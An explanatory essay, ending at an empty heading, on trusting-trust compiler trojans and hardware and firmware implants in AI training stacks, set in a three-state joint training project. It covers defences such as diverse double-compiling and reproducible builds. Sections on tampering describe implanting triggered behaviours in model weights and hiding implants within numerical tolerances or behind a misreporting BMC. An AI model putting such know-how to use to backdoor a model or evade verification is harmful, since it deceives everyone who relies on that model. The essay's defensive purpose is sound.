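# Trusting-trust attacks beneath AI training: checking compilers, firmware and chips made by others

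## The compiler trojan and the layers beneath a training run

A trusting-trust attack is a hidden change in a compiler's executable that reinserts itself whenever someone rebuilds the compiler from clean source code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the printed text of his Turing Award lecture. The attack matters to AI because every large model depends on a long chain of other people's products. The training stack is all the software, firmware and hardware that a training run depends on, from the researcher's program to the chips. If several states trained models together, some would have to rely on parts made by another state and would want a way to check those parts.

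### Source, compiler and executable

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read and review. A processor cannot run source code, so a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, a series of numbers that encode elementary instructions for one kind of chip. People can read executables with special tools, but this is slow, so reviewers nearly always read the source. They assume that the executable does what the source describes and nothing else.

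A compiler is a program, so it too has a source and an executable. Its makers often write it in the language it translates and use the old executable to compile each new version's source. Code can then pass from one executable to the next without appearing in any source file.

Thompson gave a harmless example from C, in which programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, character number 11. Whoever first adds this feature to the compiler has to put the number in the source, in a line that amounts to "on meeting `\v`, produce 11". After installing that version, the programmer can change the line to "on meeting `\v`, produce `\v`". The compiler still works, because the old executable supplies the 11 when it compiles the new source. The number is now in no source file, only in the executable and every executable that descends from it.

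### Thompson's attack

The attack exploits the same inheritance. Thompson first altered the compiler's source so that the compiler checked whether the code it was compiling matched a pattern from `login`, the Unix program that asks for a password. If it found a match, the compiler produced a version of `login` that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this change quickly.

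So he added another rule. When the text matched the compiler's own source, the compiler inserted both rules into its output. This requires a piece of code that can reproduce its own text, which sounds paradoxical, but programmers have long written such self-reproducing programs as a game. In outline:

```
compile(source):
    if source matches the login program:
        add "also accept the known password" to the output
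    if source matches this compiler:
        add both of these rules to the output
    translate everything else as usual
```

Thompson then compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting executable as the official compiler, and deleted both rules from the source. Anyone who later rebuilds the compiler from that clean source has to use the altered executable, which puts the rules back into the new compiler. It also puts the extra password back whenever someone rebuilds `login`. A reviewer could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong.

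Security engineers call any hidden malicious change in software, firmware or hardware an implant. An implant has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it then does. Thompson's compiler had one payload triggered by compiling `login` and another triggered by compiling the compiler's own source. The compiled `login` program had its own trigger, the known password. A tester could try ordinary passwords for years without setting it off, because the attacker picks the trigger and will pick something that testers are unlikely to try.

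### Where the idea came from, and what happened to the code

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, confirmed that it was their own security evaluation of Multics, published in 1974. The Pentagon's contract for Multics, a time-sharing operating system sold by Honeywell, raised an early version of the problem that a joint training project would face. The contract required Honeywell to deliver source code so that the customer could recompile the system and wipe out any change that existed only in the executables. But the evaluation pointed out that an implant in the compiler for PL/I, the language of Multics, could reinsert malicious changes into the operating system at every recompilation, and could preserve itself by detecting when the compiler was compiling itself.

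Karger and Schell tested whether an implant could travel through a manufacturer to its customers, though they did not build that compiler. They planted an implant in the Multics development system at MIT, disarmed so that it could do no harm unless someone changed one instruction. Honeywell then distributed it to the Air Force's machine in the basement of the Pentagon. The published evaluation hinted at the implant, but nobody found it until roughly a year later, when an intensive security audit at a General Motors site turned up an odd error return. By this account, Honeywell did not know it was shipping the implant, so a supplier's good faith is not enough to show that its product is free of implants.

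Thompson did build the compiler, but for decades nobody asked him for the code, as he remarked at a conference in March 2023. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, saw the video, wrote to him and got the files. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, published them with a commentary. The files contain 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, and their dates show that Thompson had finished by June 1975. Cox ran the code in an emulator of the Unix of that period. The clean compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918. With the altered compiler installed, he rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean sources, and the backdoor was still there. He also wrote a modern variant for the Go compiler, which behaved the same way.

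Thompson's code could evade one kind of inspection. The C compiler had an option that displayed its intermediate text instead of finishing the translation, and a suspicious user might well have tried it. The code checked for that option and did nothing when it was on.

The compiler did get out once, when Thompson arranged for another Unix group, known as PWB, to copy it. Cox, who compared the many tellings of the story, concludes that the group noticed something wrong because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A bug in the code added an unnecessary zero byte to a string at every generation. The group eventually broke the cycle and ended up with a clean compiler, though by Thompson's account it never found out what had been wrong. A rumour also claims that a copy reached the company BBN and let somebody log in there under the name "kt". Cox rejects it because Thompson denies it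 and the code accepted its special password only for accounts that already existed.

So the one known discovery in the field depended on the attacker's mistake. Comparing the compiler with a clean copy would have worked better. Engineers use the term "golden reference" for a design or sample they know is clean and compare others against. Anyone with the clean 10,724-byte compiler could have caught the altered one from a directory listing, but without it they would have had no reason to suspect a 12,918-byte file.

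Compiler trojans are a more realistic worry in a project whose members check executables against source than in ordinary software. Cox thinks that attackers have far easier methods, because most people install executables without checking them this way, and for ordinary software he is surely right. But when one member has to hand over source and another rebuilds everything from it, those easier methods stop working, and the compiler becomes one of the places left for a serious attacker to target.

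### One training step, from the framework to the memory

Thompson used a compiler for his demonstration, but he noted that an assembler, a loader or microcode (the lowest level of instructions, inside the processor) would also have worked. He expected detection to get harder at lower levels: "A well-installed microcode bug will be almost impossible to detect." An AI training run depends on many layers of software and hardware beneath its own code.

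In each training step, a system computes the model's predictions on a batch of text, measures how wrong they are, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training is meant to find. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers.

The researcher describes the model in a framework such as PyTorch, which lets a programmer write "multiply these two matrices" without specifying how a particular chip should do it. A machine learning compiler turns that description into kernels and a schedule for running them. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the computation. For the most common operations, the compiler often calls a kernel from a kernel library instead of generating its own. The chip's designer has tuned this library for speed and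 may release it only as executables.

The driver comes next. It runs on the server's ordinary processor as part of the operating system, and it sets aside memory on the accelerator, loads the kernels and starts them. The accelerator also has its own firmware, which is software stored on the device that runs on small control processors inside it and does jobs such as starting the chip and managing its power. The chip's circuits then fetch the weights and data from memory, multiply them, and write the results back. In current accelerators, this memory sits in stacks right beside the main chip.

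The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server board, with its own firmware and usually its own network connection. Operators use it to turn the server on or off, reinstall its software and monitor it remotely. The BMC takes no part in the training arithmetic, but it can replace the software that performs it.

A machine learning compiler does not normally compile itself, so the self-copying rule in Thompson's attack has no obvious way to work there. But engineers build the machine learning compiler, the framework, the driver and the firmware with ordinary compilers, mostly for C and related languages, and an implant in one of those compilers could affect everything the compiler builds.

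### Why honest machines disagree

One way to check a training stack is to run the same computation on two machines and compare the results. But the results can differ even when neither machine has been compromised, because their rounding errors can differ.

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, much like scientific notation. Take bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common in AI training and keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it has room only for the even numbers. Now add $a = 256$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1$, rounding after each addition:

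$$(a+b)+c = (256+1)+1 \rightarrow 256+1 \rightarrow 256$$

$$a+(b+c) = 256+(1+1) = 256+2 = 258$$

The exact sum 257 lies halfway between two numbers that the format can hold, and the usual rule rounds it to 256. In the first line this happens twice, so both ones are lost. In the second line the ones are added together first, and their sum, 2, is large enough to change the total. Formats with more digits have the same problem at larger numbers. In the 32-bit format that accelerators commonly use for running totals, it occurs with $a = 16{,}777{,}216$.

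Each entry of a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. For speed, a kernel splits the sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and then combines them, and different chips and libraries split it differently. A machine that always adds in the same order gets the same bits every time, but some kernels combine the pieces in whatever order they finish, so the same machine can produce different bits from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference carries forward and may grow.

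Anyone who compares results from two different machines must therefore set a tolerance, the largest numerical difference they will accept as ordinary rounding. If the tolerance is too tight, uncompromised machines will fail the check. If it is loose enough for them to pass, an implant whose effects stay within it will pass too.

### Three members, three questions

Suppose that three states run a joint training project. Member A designs the accelerators and writes their libraries. Member B fabricates the chips and assembles the servers. Member C does neither, and wants to verify that the machines train the model everyone agreed on and do nothing else. "Can we trust this cluster?" is too vague for C's inspectors to work with. It helps to break it into three questions, because the evidence that answers one of them may tell C nothing about the others:

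- Does the executable match the source?
- Does the source do only what it should?
- Does the hardware execute it faithfully?

Thompson's attack produces a compiler whose executable doesn't match its source code. Diverse double-compiling can detect this by rebuilding the compiler from source, starting with a second, independent compiler, and comparing the result bit for bit with the original. The method requires source code, so a checker can't use it on a kernel library that the supplier provides only as an executable.

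Even if the match holds, Wheeler notes in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the compiler is not necessarily benign. His example is a Microsoft compiler, part of Visual Studio 2015, that users in 2016 found was quietly adding telemetry calls (code that reports on a program's use) to the programs it compiled. If a compiler's source contains such a feature, a faithful translation will contain it too. A successful match lets C read the source instead of the executable, but somebody still has to read it. Karger and Schell recall the same gap in the Pentagon's plan to recompile Multics, since recompiling source that an attacker has altered only helps the attacker.

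Even if the software is clean, A or B could add a hardware trojan, an implant in a chip's circuits, during design or manufacture, and the machine could then do something other than what the software specifies. Wheeler thinks the idea behind diverse double-compiling could in principle extend to hardware, but he names two obstacles. The first is legal. Chips contain blocks of circuitry licensed from other firms, and those firms typically forbid the chip's designers and manufacturers to obtain or use the details, so A may not be entitled to know everything that is on its own accelerator. The second is that there is no easy way to establish that two chips are the same, whereas C can compare two files bit by bit in moments. C would also need a clean chip to compare with, but every accelerator in the project comes from A's designs and B's factory.

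## Listing the components and what tampering with each could achieve

C's inspectors need a list of the parts before they can answer any of those questions. One example is NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack (a cabinet of equipment) in which 72 accelerators and 36 host processors (the servers' ordinary processors) work as one machine. NVIDIA roughly fills Member A's role, while the chipmaker TSMC and the firms that assemble the servers fill Member B's.

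### An inventory of one rack

The firmware list is a good place to start because somebody can later replace anything that has its own version number. NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* lists 23 such items for release 1.0.6: ten on the trays that hold the accelerators, nine on the switch trays that connect them, and four in the power shelves.

That list leaves out most of the software. NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026) has a broader list that adds the operating system, the driver and the cluster management tools. But cuDNN, the company's kernel library for neural networks, and NCCL, which passes results between accelerators, appear only in its glossary. C would have to add the libraries by examining the training software.

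C would also have to find out who makes each part. Henry Fund (2025), a university investment fund, lists NVIDIA's heavy reliance on TSMC to make its chips as a risk. *Add device tree for Nvidia's GB200NVL BMC* (Thai, 2025) identifies the BMC's chip in the previous rack as ASPEED's, and *Add device tree for NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC* (Huang, 2026) does the same for the next rack. The GB300 probably uses an ASPEED chip too, since its BMC firmware still carries the older rack's name in NVIDIA's release notes. For the memory, the names below come from IntuitionLabs, a vendor's blog that describes the previous rack, so C should confirm them from purchase records. Foxconn assembles many of these machines, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ‘Cutting-Edge’ Vera Rubin AI Servers Are Already in Development by Foxconn* cites an estimate of 60% for its share of the next generation.

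| Part | Designer | Maker | Assembler | Source and signer of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | NVIDIA | TSMC | Foxconn or another server firm | NVIDIA; file marked as signed |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix or Micron | SK Hynix or Micron | Chip packager, which joins it to the accelerator | No separate update listed |
| Host processor | NVIDIA, with cores from Arm | TSMC | Server firm | NVIDIA; file marked as signed |
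| Network card | NVIDIA | Contract chipmaker, probably TSMC | Server firm | NVIDIA; C must ask who signs |
| BMC | ASPEED (chip) | Contract chipmaker | Server firm | NVIDIA; file marked as signed |
| Power supply | Delta or LiteOn | Delta or LiteOn | Server firm | Distributed by NVIDIA; C must ask who signs |
| Driver | NVIDIA | n/a | n/a | NVIDIA; C must ask who signs |
| Libraries | NVIDIA | n/a | n/a | NVIDIA; C must ask who signs |

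A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and a device can use it to reject files from anyone else. In NVIDIA's update guide, the file names for the BMC and the accelerator trays include the words "prod-signed", while those for the network cards and power shelves do not. A file name is weak evidence of whether a file is signed, so for every row, C should ask who holds the key and whether the device refuses unsigned files.

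A valid signature may cover code the signer did not write. For a related server, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* lists firmware for parts by Broadcom, Intel, Delta, LiteON and Micron in a single release. When C accepts an update from A, it may also be accepting code from several other companies, some of them in states outside the project.

### Four effects of tampering

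Tampering could leak data, halt the training run, degrade the model or implant a chosen behaviour in it. These effects differ most in how much the attacker has to know about the run to cause them.

To leak data, an attacker needs a way to send it out of the building more than knowledge of the model. The network card provides one, and so does the BMC if it has its own connection. The main obstacle is size. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send at a gigabit per second but half a year at a megabit per second. Almost any channel could carry a 32-byte encryption key, which could be enough if the attacker already has access to an encrypted copy of the weights.

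An attacker needs the least knowledge to halt the run, for example by making a power supply shut down on a chosen date. The staff would notice and restart from the last saved copy, so the usual damage is delay. Because hardware also fails by itself, C might never be able to prove sabotage.

An implant could degrade the model by making the accelerators occasionally return slightly wrong results. Its designer needs to know only that the chip will be multiplying matrices. The degradation is harder to notice than a halt because nobody knows how good the model would otherwise have been, and comparing results between machines won't reveal errors within the allowed tolerance. But training can absorb some noise, so errors small enough to hide may also do little harm.

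A model with an implanted behaviour acts normally until it meets a trigger, and then does what the attacker wants, such as overlooking a certain kind of flaw in the code it is reviewing. This is the most serious of the four because the behaviour is in the weights, so every member that copies the model copies it too, and replacing the rack afterwards would not remove it.

General lists of what hardware trojans can do cover the first three effects better than the fourth. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, lists trojans that make hardware unusable, send out sensitive information, or make a chip operate abnormally in response to incoming signals. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) adds degraded reliability and privilege escalation,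 or giving a program rights it should not have. Both papers are about chips in general, where there is no model to corrupt.

### The knowledge-gap argument

The fourth effect seems hard to achieve through a chip's circuits, because designers fix those circuits long before training begins, often by years. At that point the weights do not exist, and the project may not have settled the model's size, vocabulary or training data, so a designer can't build in a change to a model that is still so undefined.

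A simplified picture of one training step shows how large the gap is. Let $w_t$ be the list of all $n$ weights at step $t$, $g_t$ the correction computed from the current batch, $\eta$ a small step size, and $e_t$ an error that an implant adds:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(g_t + e_t)$$

Almost any large enough $e_t$ will degrade the model. To implant a behaviour, the errors have to push the weights in a particular direction $d$, and that direction depends on what the weights currently are. If $d$ has length 1 and the error points in a random direction, then on average

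$$(e_t \cdot d)^2 = \frac{|e_t|^2}{n}$$

With a trillion weights, the useful part of the error is typically a millionth of its length, and the useful parts from different steps partly cancel. This understates the attacker's chances, because changes in many different directions can usually produce a real behaviour. If $k$ independent directions would work, the fraction on the right becomes $k/n$, but $k$ would have to be enormous for blind errors to be useful.

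So an attacker who wants a chosen behaviour from a fixed circuit has to make up for the missing knowledge. The circuit can recognise a fixed pattern, receive instructions later, or give a person access to the weights.

Of these, only a fixed pattern needs no help after manufacture. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor that responds to such a pattern in the input whatever the model's weights are, but they inserted it through a machine learning compiler, which has access to the model's structure. A circuit might do something similar by detecting a particular pattern of repeated words. A model gets the same row of numbers each time it looks up the same word, whatever values training has given that row, so the circuit could detect the pattern in any model. Making the model write a particular sentence would be harder, because the circuit must also output the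 right numbers for the words in that sentence, and a project can choose its vocabulary after the chips are made.

Later instructions remove most of this difficulty. They could arrive over the network, in an update or in the training data. Training data passes through the accelerators even in a building with no outside connection, and it may include web pages that anybody can write. C therefore can't block these instructions just by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks.

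If the circuit only gives a person access to the weights, its designer doesn't have to predict anything. That person can study the finished or half-finished model and carry out the rest of the attack. Dorschel and colleagues designed a trojan of this general kind, a privilege-escalation backdoor in Ibex, a small open processor core. A BMC that can reach the host's memory could serve the same purpose without any altered circuit.

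### How well the argument holds

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which stack many copies of the same few operations, and this regularity weakens the argument somewhat. Chip designers now build circuits for those operations, including softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that determine how much each earlier word counts. In its Rubin generation, NVIDIA doubled the rate at which each processing unit computes the 32-bit exponentials for softmax, from 16 to 32 per clock cycle. Someone designing that circuit knows years in advance what it will mostly be used for, and could corrupt that step and leave the others alone. But what a given score means still depends on the weights, so knowing where to interfere helps an attacker much more with degrading a model than with implanting a behaviour.

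Updatable firmware is a bigger problem for the argument. NVIDIA's three listed GB300 releases each contain a different version of the accelerator's firmware. Whoever writes the next version can know the model's structure and vocabulary, and perhaps have an earlier model from the same project. A trojan in the circuits could then be quite general, because a firmware update could supply the details.

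A joint project's own arrangements also narrow the gap. Member A helps choose the model's structure, so it knows far more than an outside chip designer would. A project that lasts for years will also buy more than one generation of chips. Wccftech puts only six to eight months between the start of large-scale GB300 production and the arrival of Vera Rubin, the next rack. The people designing the hardware for a later delivery may already have seen the project's first models.

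The argument is therefore sound for a fixed circuit acting alone, and C can reasonably worry less about that case. But it offers no reassurance about leaks or halts, little about degradation, and almost none about anyone who can still change the software.

### Makers and maintainers

Makers design, fabricate and assemble the parts, and they act before acceptance, the point at which C inspects the delivery and agrees to its use. Maintainers supply updates and can act each time they do. The same company may do both. NVIDIA designs the chips and writes their firmware, and Lenovo assembles its own version of the GB300 rack and distributes updates to buyers through its download site.

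C can check a maker's work once, by holding back a sample from each delivery. If C misses an implant in the circuits, no update can remove it. C can then only avoid the part or stop using it, which is one argument for domestic chip programmes. By contrast, C can often undo a maintainer's bad update by restoring the old version, but it has to repeat its checks for every new update.

The amount of work varies greatly between parts. Across the three GB300 releases, six of the 23 items changed in both updates, including the firmware of the accelerators, the network cards and the host processor. The power-shelf firmware from Delta and LiteOn did not change, and NVIDIA's July 2026 list still has the same versions. Some files are large. For the switch trays in this family of racks, NVIDIA gives the size of the BMC file as 65 megabytes, about 6,000 times the size of the clean compiler Thompson started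 from.

C could ask the members to freeze all firmware during a run. This would keep maintainers out but leave known faults and security holes unfixed, and it goes against the suppliers' advice. Lenovo tells customers to install the latest firmware with a new rack. A freeze also requires a reliable way to confirm which versions are running. Lenovo's instructions tell operators to check the versions through the BMC, so an implant there could report the expected versions instead of the real ones.

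### Several parties acting together

Dividing the work between A and B protects C only as long as A and B do not cooperate. According to Rekhi and colleagues, an attacker can insert a trojan into a chip's circuits at three stages: design, integration (joining blocks of circuitry from different sources) and manufacturing. They rate the threat at 10 when the parties at all three stages collude, 8 when the manufacturer is not involved and 6 when the designer is not involved.

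On this account, the designer matters more than the manufacturer because someone who knows the chip's internals can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. A manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where an inspector is more likely to find it. Collusion also raises the number of trojans, and so the chance that at least one survives inspection. Testing gets special attention because a compromised tester would let bad chips through.

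If A designs and integrates the chips, it would rate an 8 without any help from B. C should not read much into the figure. The scale is relative and reflects the judgement of Rekhi and colleagues, so C can use it to tell which of two threats is worse, but not by how much. The scale also covers only circuits, so the example leaves out the firmware maintainer, who may be the greatest danger to a training run.

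The low rating for manufacturers is also open to question. Dorschel and colleagues studied attacks that swap one standard building block of a chip for another without adding circuitry. In all four manufacturing processes they examined, they found blocks with different functions that looked identical or nearly identical in microscope images. Those processes are much older than the ones used for current accelerators, but the one with the smallest features was the most vulnerable. The researchers also note that one person with access to the design files could make the swap, so B's government and management might not know about it.

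C's best protection here is probably to have A compare B's chips with A's own layout, and to have somebody other than B test the chips. Neither step helps much if A and B are colluding.

### What to check first

None of these works ranks the parts of a training stack for inspection, so the order below is an inference from the evidence above. It gives priority to parts that someone can change after acceptance, that can reach the weights, and that connect to the outside.

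1. **The BMC and other management controllers.** They can replace other software, they usually have a network connection, and C depends on them to learn which firmware is installed.
2. **Firmware for the accelerators, host processors and network cards, together with the driver.** Suppliers change these often, and they handle the weights or the traffic that could carry them away.
3. **The machine learning compiler, the kernel libraries and the ordinary compilers that build them.** They are close to the model's structure, and an inventory based on firmware lists would miss them.
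4. **The circuits of the accelerators and host processors.** An implant here is permanent and expensive to find, but the knowledge gap limits what it can do without help from the first three groups.
5. **High-bandwidth memory.** It holds the weights, but NVIDIA lists no separate updates for it, and it has no outside connection of its own.
6. **Power supplies.** The likeliest effect is a halt, which everyone would see, and the firmware rarely changes.

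The order of the list depends on what a member fears and what the members can enforce. If C cared only about leaks, the network cards would move to the top. If the members could enforce a complete firmware freeze, the circuits would move up, because makers would then have the last chance to tamper.

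## Rebuilding compilers from source

C can start by checking whether executables match their source. Recompiling the supplied source with the supplied compiler is not enough, since Thompson's compiler would pass that test. Diverse double-compiling adds a second compiler, obtained elsewhere, to catch such a compiler. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler turned it into a tested method with a formal proof in his 2009 dissertation.

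### The procedure

Call the executable under test $U$ and its supposed source $s_U$. An earlier compiler, the parent $P$, produced $U$, and C needs the parent's source $s_P$ too. The parent is often just the previous version. Its source may even be identical to $s_U$, because makers often compile a new compiler with itself. C also needs a second compiler, $T$. If $c(s, X)$ stands for the executable that compiler $X$ produces from source $s$, the supplier claims that $U = c(s_U, P)$. C checks the claim in three steps:

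1. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler: $X_1 = c(s_P, T)$.
2. Compile the source of the compiler under test with the result: $X_2 = c(s_U, X_1)$.
3. Compare $X_2$ with $U$ bit for bit.

$X_1$ will look nothing like $P$, because two different compilers almost never produce identical executables. People often raise this as an objection, but C never compares $X_1$ with $P$. Both carry out the same source, $s_P$, so they should give the same output for the same input. Wheeler's example is a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will translate it into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so its output is another executable.

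### A clean case and a corrupted one

Each executable has a pair of labels, one for what it does and one for the style of instructions its compiler produces. A clean $U$ is $(u, p)$, meaning that it does what $s_U$ describes, in the style of instructions that the parent produces. When an executable $(b, g)$ compiles $s_U$, the output is $(u, b)$. The $g$ drops out because it affects how fast a compiler runs but not what it produces. The style that the second compiler produces, $t$, therefore disappears after the second compilation. In the table, a star marks a self-copying implant.

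| | Clean compiler | Corrupted compiler | Corrupted, and $T$ has the same implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$, as supplied | (u, p) | (u*, p) | (u*, p) |
| Recompiled with the supplier's parent | (u, p), match | (u*, p), match | (u*, p), match |
| $X_1$ | (p, t) | (p, t) | (p*, t) |
| $X_2$ | (u, p) | (u, p) | (u*, p) |
| Result | Match | Mismatch | Match, wrongly |

Wheeler tried the first two cases on a pair of small Lisp compilers by the researcher Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both translated an ordinary factorial program identically, and both could reproduce themselves from the correct source. Only compiling a stand-in for the `login` program revealed the difference. When Wheeler used an ordinary Lisp system as the second compiler, the result matched the correct executable but not the corrupted one. The corrupted version had about 270 extra lines, including a copy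 of the `login` source for recognizing that program, which a correct compiler would not need.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler proved two main results, and they need different assumptions.

If $X_2$ and $U$ match, then $U$ does exactly what $s_U$ describes. This assumes that $T$ translates the parent's source accurately, that the parent's source describes a compiler able to translate $s_U$ correctly, and that C ran the steps on the right files with a trustworthy comparison program. The conclusion holds even if compilation is not deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

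The assumption about the parent's source is easy to overlook. Suppose someone puts an implant openly into the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If C tests version 3 with version 2 as its parent, $T$ will compile the implant into $X_1$, which will add it to $X_2$. $X_2$ will then match the corrupted executable, and C will find nothing wrong in the source of version 3. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack. To counter it, reviewers must also read the parent's source, and ideally C should test every release before anyone compiles with it.

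The other result is that $X_2$ and $U$ will match if nobody has tampered with anything. Unlike the first result, this one requires the parent to compile deterministically. It also requires complete source, including the build instructions and settings, and $U$ must have come from the process that the supplier describes. A mismatch therefore shows only that at least one of these assumptions, including the absence of tampering, is false. C should investigate a mismatch and be slow to accuse A of sabotage.

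It is usually impossible to prove that the second compiler lacks the same implant, but C can make it very unlikely. The second compiler may be slow, full of bugs or even malicious, as long as none of this affects how it translates one program, $s_P$. C can choose it after the delivery, repeat the test with several others, or keep one of the compilers secret. C can also write one itself or have an AI system write one. Wheeler recommends a compiler that shares no code with the compiler under test and was never compiled by any of that compiler's ancestors. An old copy from protected original media is also a good choice, since its makers could hardly have planned for a compiler that did not yet exist. He also suggests using a different kind of computer, which for C should mean one that neither A nor B supplied.

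### What happened with real compilers

Wheeler's first attempts on two real C compilers both ended in mismatches, and none of the causes was malicious.

David A. Wheeler began with tcc, a small C compiler, and used the much larger GCC as the second compiler. At first, the rebuilt tcc did not match the original, for two reasons. A bug made tcc mishandle a type of number conversion when it compiled itself, so it chose longer but equivalent forms of some instructions. It also stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes, leaving whatever was already in memory in the last two. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the results matched.

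GCC was harder to check. Wheeler wanted to test the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built, so he had to build a fresh copy. He chose the old version 3.0.4 partly because Intel's compiler, which he used as his second compiler, could not easily compile three newer versions. The finished executable contained the name of the folder where he had built it, so both builds had to use the same folder name. Contrary to the documentation, GCC's build scripts also failed to rebuild one library at the second stage, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. Wheeler describes tracking down this problem as extremely time-consuming. After he corrected the scripts, all seven files matched, including the 6.2-megabyte main compiler.

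Wheeler's GCC test did not cover the assembler, the linker (which joins pieces of compiled code) or the operating system. GCC writes assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, and the assembler is a separate program that turns this into an executable. An implant in the assembler could have altered both results in the same way, so they would still have matched. Wheeler notes that a checker can include these programs in the test by treating them as part of the compiler, but this takes more source code and more work.

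Few others have used the method. On his website, Wheeler describes one use of it outside his own experiments, on the C compiler in GNU Mes. Its developers rebuilt the compiler on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical bits each time. He points out that this adds only limited confidence, because all three rebuilds depended on GCC and many of the same components.

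### Reproducible builds

Many of Wheeler's difficulties came from builds that nobody could repeat. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists timestamps and the names of build folders as the most common reasons builds are not reproducible.

Debian, another Linux distribution, has made the most visible recent progress. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software had begun to block new packages that cannot be reproduced, along with existing packages that stop being reproducible. Packages that already failed can stay for now, and Gevers said in a follow-up message that the team would allow exceptions. Levsen reports that a server that rebuilds what Debian distributes reproduced 97.2% of the packages in the coming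 release for ordinary PC processors, with 512 source packages still failing. The rate for security updates to the current release was only 82.7%. That sample is small, with 15 failing packages, but the failures matter because operators have to install security updates quickly.

These rebuilds would not detect Thompson's attack, because Debian's server deliberately repeats the original build process with the same compiler. C needs both reproducible builds, which can reveal tampering with one build machine, and diverse double-compiling, which can reveal a corrupt compiler. It needs reproducible builds first, because without them a mismatch is very weak evidence of a corrupt compiler.

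### Starting from 357 bytes

Bootstrapping is another way to deal with the inherited compiler, which builds everything up from a program small enough for a person to check in full. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that Guix, a Linux distribution, could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring comments. Its own source is its bytes written as hexadecimal digits, with comments, so Guix counts the executable as source.

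Each tool then builds a slightly more capable one. Starting from hex0, a series of simple tools leads to M2-Planet, a compiler for a small part of C. M2-Planet builds Mes, and Mes builds tcc, which leads to GCC 2.95.3 and later to GCC 4.9.4. An implant would have to be in the seed or in source code that anyone can read.

The chain needs old versions because modern tools are harder to start from nothing. GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, and the same project's standard C library has required Python since 2018. The chain still had gaps in 2023. Guix used a 25-megabyte executable, about 73,000 times the size of the seed, to run the first builds. The process ran on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and worked only on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026), listed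 on Wheeler's website, starts from the standard Unix command interpreter.

A GCC built this way would give C a good second compiler because its whole ancestry is known. The host processors in the GB300 rack use Arm cores, which the 2023 version did not support, but C could run the bootstrap on a PC and use the resulting GCC to produce code for Arm. The members could also run the bootstrap separately on different hardware and compare the results.

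### How past attacks came to light

The closest real case to Thompson's attack is one that Wheeler quotes from a programmer named Mike Stute. A former graduate student had altered a compiler to put hidden messages into a program and a backdoor into `login`, and recompiling the compiler from source did not remove the changes. Stute took 15 days to suspect the compiler. This is one person's recollection, so it shows at most that such an attack is plausible outside a demonstration.

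Better-documented attacks tampered with parts of the build process other than the compiler. Induc, a virus that antivirus firms identified in 2009, altered one of the Delphi compiler's libraries so that programs built on an infected computer carried the virus to other Delphi users. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software, which added malicious code to the apps they built. Security firms exposed this attack, known as XcodeGhost, and one of them, FireEye, estimated that it had affected more than 4,000 apps. SUNSPOT, malware on a build system at the software company SolarWinds, inserted a backdoor into its Orion product. FireEye found the backdoor in 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network.

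Two other cases involved getting the wrong source or package. In 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public package index. Test versions of PyTorch depended on a package with the same name from PyTorch's own server, but the installer downloaded the public one instead. The PyTorch team discovered the substitution and warned users within days. In 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins had become slightly slower and found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Part of the backdoor was in a build script that was in the official release but not in the public source repository.

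Nobody discovered any of these attacks by rebuilding the software and comparing the bits. A rebuild on a clean machine could have exposed Induc, XcodeGhost and SUNSPOT, and Wheeler recommends it as the defence against attacks like the one on SolarWinds. A rebuild would have missed the xz backdoor if the checker had started from the official release, since a faithful rebuild would have included the malicious script. So the members need to agree on which files count as the source, including every build script, and record a cryptographic hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does).

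### Working through a training stack

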